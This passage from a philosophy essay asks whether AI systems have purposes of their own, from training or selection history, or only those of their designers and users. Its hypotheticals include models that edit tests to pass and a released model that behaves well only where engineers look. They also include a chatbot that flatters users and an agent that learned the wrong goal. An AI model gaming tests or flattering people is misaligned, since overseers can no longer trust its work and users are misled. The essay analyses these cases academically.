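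Training can also produce a goal that no person had. Suppose the makers of the mental health software reward it whenever a user reports feeling better, and it learns to cheer users up with jokes over several messages before asking how they feel. Training kept the jokes because they led to good reports. The makers wanted people to get better, and none of them aimed to collect cheerful answers from people who were still ill. Popa could call this a failed attempt at the makers' goal. It is a failure by the makers' standard, but that standard concerns what the software should have been doing and leaves open what the jokes were for.

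### What people use a system for

Philosophers disagree about what gives even a simple artefact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists the main candidates: the designers' intentions, the users' practices, the history of selection and use, and the artefact's role in a larger system, as with a spam filter in an email program.

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Williams (2026) bases a system's functions on people's intentions rather than on its history. Iwan Williams presented the paper on 2 July 2026 at ESPP, a European conference on philosophy and psychology. In 2025 Williams had judged a language model's successes by the outcomes that stabilised its behaviour in training. Williams now relies on *deployment functions*. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or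 use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training taught it only to predict the next word.

Neural networks have parts that nobody designed, and Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that these parts can't get functions from engineers' intentions. A watchmaker who adds a second hand has a belief about what it will do. The engineers who train a network know how the training works, but they usually have no beliefs about what a particular group of weights does, so they can't intend it to do anything specific.

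Williams answers that people need intentions only about the whole system. A part's deployment function is what it does to help the system do what people want from it. Williams gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the plates help it do that. Williams therefore thinks that forming plates was the minerals' function.

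This answers Hurshman well by showing how an intention about a whole can give a function to a part that nobody understands. It is a weaker reason to give up the historical account. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because earlier structures had lasted, then the plates help to explain why later concrete had those minerals, so the plates also have a function on an etiological account. The two accounts differ about the first batch, which had no such past. Its plates resisted fracture just as well as later ones, and it seems natural to say that they had a function.

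Williams also compares deployment functions with Cummins's functions, which describe what a part contributes without implying that it should. Deployment functions set a standard, so a part can malfunction, and a state that is supposed to carry information about something can misrepresent it. Etiological functions have these advantages too, but Williams prefers deployment functions because researchers who study the inside of networks want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people use the systems for now. These researchers care much less about how the parts behaved in training.

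To fix a model's error, developers often need to know how the model produced it more than how the model was trained. If a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the company wants to know which part led to the wrong answer, and it doesn't help much to know that next-word training may have rewarded the same answer. But history is useful for predicting failures. Someone who knew that the coin had always been at the right-hand end during training might expect the CoinRun agent to run past a coin placed elsewhere, which they would not expect if they knew only that people used the agent to collect coins.

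Deployment functions are a poor guide to goals because they change whenever people change their plans. Suppose a museum installs the CoinRun agent to show visitors a system that ignores coins. Ignoring coins is now its deployment function, although its weights, its movements and the explanation for them haven't changed. Different users can also give one system opposite functions. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write false invoices, then writing them is one of its deployment functions, and the part that makes it refuse is malfunctioning. For the company that trained it to refuse, the same part is working properly. Functions can vary with the user in this way, but it would be odd to say that the chatbot acquires a new goal each time someone finds a new use for it.

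### Selection by people and selection by nature

The case that the history belongs to the model begins with Wright, who treated conscious and natural selection alike. In both, something is there because of its consequences, and his formula applies whether or not anyone foresaw them. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, goes further, arguing that neither a maker's intentions nor present uses can determine what an artefact is for, and applies the etiological account to artefacts as well as to living things. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, offers a single definition for functions that come from evolution and from human intention. This definition adds to the etiological account a requirement that the item contribute to a goal.

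If this is right, training can give a system purposes even when designers are involved. But Wright's formula also covers a rifle's safety catch, so it doesn't show that the purposes are the system's own. A trained model differs from the safety catch because training changed how the model itself chooses its actions, based on the results of those actions. Suppose a model has learned to run a faulty program before editing it, because doing so led to successful repairs. If the company that trained it closed and everyone forgot what the model was for, it would still run programs first, and for the same reason as before.

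*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers several possible sources of an AI system's purposes, including its designers' intentions and whatever promotes the system's own survival, or the nearest equivalent, as if it were an organism. The book proposes choosing whichever notion of purpose would give interpreters the most knowledge. Survival is a strange standard for a model that does nothing to preserve itself. But dispositions inside the model last or fade depending on the reward they lead to, and this can give them a purpose distinct from both the designers' intentions and the model's survival.

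### Two purposes in one system

Millikan's theory has room for both the designers' purposes and those that come from training. Besides direct proper functions, which an item gets from its own lineage, it includes derived proper functions, which an item gets from whatever produced it. Roloff explains these using the waggle dance, by which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. The mechanism that produces the dance has the function of making a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location, and thereby sending other bees there. If the nectar is to the southeast, the dance has the function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has ever performed exactly that dance before. Slightly simplified, an item has a derived proper function F if and only if

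(1) its producer has the functions of making such an item and of achieving F,

(2) the producer achieves F by first making the item, and

(3) the producer made this item in roughly the way that normally leads to such items.

Condition (2) keeps the dance from inheriting every function of the bee's body. The dance has the function of bringing in nectar, because the bee uses the dance to bring in nectar, but it doesn't have the function of keeping the bee warm.

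On Millikan's view, the same idea covers the things people make. An intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. People often do this by making something, which then inherits the purpose. So a new kind of mousetrap is for catching mice even if it has never caught one. It would still have this purpose if its inventor misjudged the spring and it couldn't catch any. Millikan points out that such failures can happen because producers sometimes work under conditions that are not normal for them.

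*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them probably have proper functions, but rejects the view that intentions are purposeful only because of their biological function. This dispute matters little for trained models, because engineers have purposes that a model can inherit, whether or not those purposes ultimately rest on biology.

A model can have one purpose from its designers and another from its training. Suppose a news company wants readers to see articles they will be glad to have read. It trains a program to choose headlines, with a reward of 1 for every click. Of every 100 readers who see a sensational headline, 30 click and 3 are glad afterwards. Of every 100 who see a plain one, 10 click and 8 are glad. Sensational headlines earn an average reward of 0.3 and plain ones 0.1, so the program learns to choose sensational ones.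 Its choices have the function of getting clicks, because training reinforced them for that. They also have the derived function of pleasing readers, because the company made the program for that purpose, but they please fewer readers than plain headlines would.

The two purposes are compatible, but they explain different things. If the company had cared only about advertising income and had used the same reward, training would have produced the same program. If it had still wanted to please readers but had rewarded the program when they were glad, the averages would have been 0.03 and 0.08, and the program would have learned to choose plain headlines. The reward therefore explains what the program does, and the company's intention affected the program's choices only through the reward it picked. The intention also explains why the company should be disappointed.

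If the reward were the total number of clicks in a visit, the program could also learn to show one headline to get clicks on later ones. It might then have a goal by Butlin's condition, and that goal would more plausibly be clicks than readers' pleasure. The conflict in CoinRun was different, because the programmers both intended the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but the agent learned a different goal.

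A model seems to inherit its designers' purpose even when they have chosen a bad reward. Condition (3) requires roughly normal production, but Roloff argues that learning still produces things with derived functions when a drug hijacks it, and a misleading reward seems a similar case. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reaches a compatible view. Nothing in an artefact limits it to the function its makers intended, whereas a horse's nature prevents it from growing into a cow. People also impose ends on an AI system at several levels, through training, evaluation and deployment. The system can therefore malfunction by its makers' standard while working according to its actual structure. The headline program does this, and it also works well by the standard of its own training.

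### Whether a model borrows its history from the raters

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that a language model's states can be about the world. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that training is genuine selection but argues that the model borrows its connection to the world from the people who rate it. A frog whose eyes mislead it goes hungry, so the things its states are about also affect whether it survives. A language model is selected for matching raters' judgements of text. The raters know about fires and cats, but the model has never encountered either. The same objection could apply to goals, since a model that borrows its selection history from raters might also borrow its purposes from them.

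Cojocariu holds that in living things, the organism whose states have content is always the one whose survival is at stake. But the standard an organism is selected by can lie in someone else's judgement without making the history someone else's. Whether a collie left puppies often depended on a shepherd's approval. Females play a similar role in many songbird species, where males whose songs appeal to them leave more offspring. The females' preferences set the standard, but the song is still the male's, and he sings it to attract a mate.

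Cojocariu could answer that the collie sees the sheep and the male bird meets the female, whereas a model trained on text never encounters anything it writes about. This difference is important for what the model's states refer to, but a model could be trying to win the raters' approval even if none of its states referred to cats. The difference also doesn't hold for every kind of training. A model that learns to repair programs runs them, receives their error messages, and earns a reward that depends on whether they pass the tests. People wrote those tests, but no rater judges the model's repairs.

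In another of Cojocariu's examples, settlers take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon speak differently about going outside, which would now kill them, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model tracks texts about a world and not the world itself. The example shows that training fitted the model to past conditions, but selection always fits things to past conditions. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for millions of years was the sea. On a beach with hotels, this outdated tendency can lead them to the road, but it is still their own.

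### Copies of a model

If the history belongs to the model, we still need to say what counts as the model. A trained network is a long list of numbers, and a company may run thousands of copies of it at once. None of these copies went through training, but each got its dispositions from the original, as the copy of DQN's weights did. If a copy runs a faulty program before editing it, that is because the original learned to do so when running programs first led to repairs during training. The history is therefore better attributed to the lineage of weights than to any one file.

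Copies of a model can also gain separate histories. The characters in Park and colleagues' virtual town shared one language model but had separate memories. If one character learned that a neighbour ignored invitations and so stopped inviting that neighbour, deleting the character's memory would remove this disposition without changing the model's weights. The history of a disposition belongs to whatever stores the disposition, which may be a set of weights, a file of notes or both.

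Copying gives designers another way to affect what a model is for. Suppose engineers train a network five times from different random starting weights, and every model gets nearly all programs to pass their tests. Three do it by editing the tests and two by repairing the programs. The engineers read samples of the work and release one of the two that make repairs. The engineers favoured repairing over editing, although the reward did not. The copies that customers use exist because the engineers saw that the original model repaired programs.

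Sober would point out that the engineers' choice doesn't explain why the original repairs programs. But the copies exist because of what the original did, so repairing programs meets Millikan's condition that the effect help explain why the item exists. In this case the designers' intention has become part of the model's selection history, and the purpose they intended matches the one the model was selected for, but only in the behavior the engineers could see. If the released model repairs programs in the samples and edits tests elsewhere, the engineers have selected it for making a good impression on them.

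### Models trained from other models

Developers often make a new model by training an old one further. Suppose a law firm trains a copy of the program-repairing model further, using only legal documents. A weight that makes no difference to the error has a gradient of zero, so the habit of running programs first may survive because the new training doesn't affect it. On Godfrey-Smith's view, which ties functions to recent selection, the habit would eventually lose its function, as the penguin's flippers lost the function of flight. It still seems right to say that the habit is for repairing programs after a week of training on legal documents, but this would be much less clear after ten successive models trained without any programs.

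Developers can also train a new network to imitate an old one's successes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts to repair programs, and in half of them it runs the program first. As before, 60 per cent of the attempts that begin this way succeed, compared with 20 per cent of the others. That gives 300 successes that began with running the program and 100 that didn't. If a new network learns to imitate only these 400 successes, it will run the program first 75 per cent of the time. If it then makes 1,000 attempts of its own, it will have 450 successes that began that way and 50 that didn't. A third network trained on those successes will run the program first 90 per cent of the time, and a fourth, trained on the third's, about 96 per cent.

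The ratio between the two ways of starting triples with each new network, much as the ratio of runners to non-runners doubled among the rabbits. This series comes closer to Hull's definition of selection than ordinary gradient descent does, because the attempts vary, their results depend on the programs, and the next network copies the successful ones. The history also extends beyond any single network, since the fourth one runs programs first largely because of what the three earlier networks did. This would still be the explanation if the engineers deleted those three.

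Sometimes developers reuse only the recipe (the code, the data and the reward) and none of the old weights or outputs. The new model is then related to the old one roughly as a child's heart is related to its mother's, with the recipe playing the role of the genes. Recipes also have a selection history, because companies reuse the ones whose models did well and drop the others.

The standard at this level can differ from the reward, and no one has to intend it. For example, two companies' chatbots might answer equally well, but one company's recipe happens to produce a chatbot that flatters its users. More of those users come back, the company keeps the recipe, and its rival gives up. Later models from that recipe flatter people partly because earlier flattery brought customers back. By Wright's formula, the function of the flattery is therefore to bring customers back, even if the company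 believes they return for the accurate answers.
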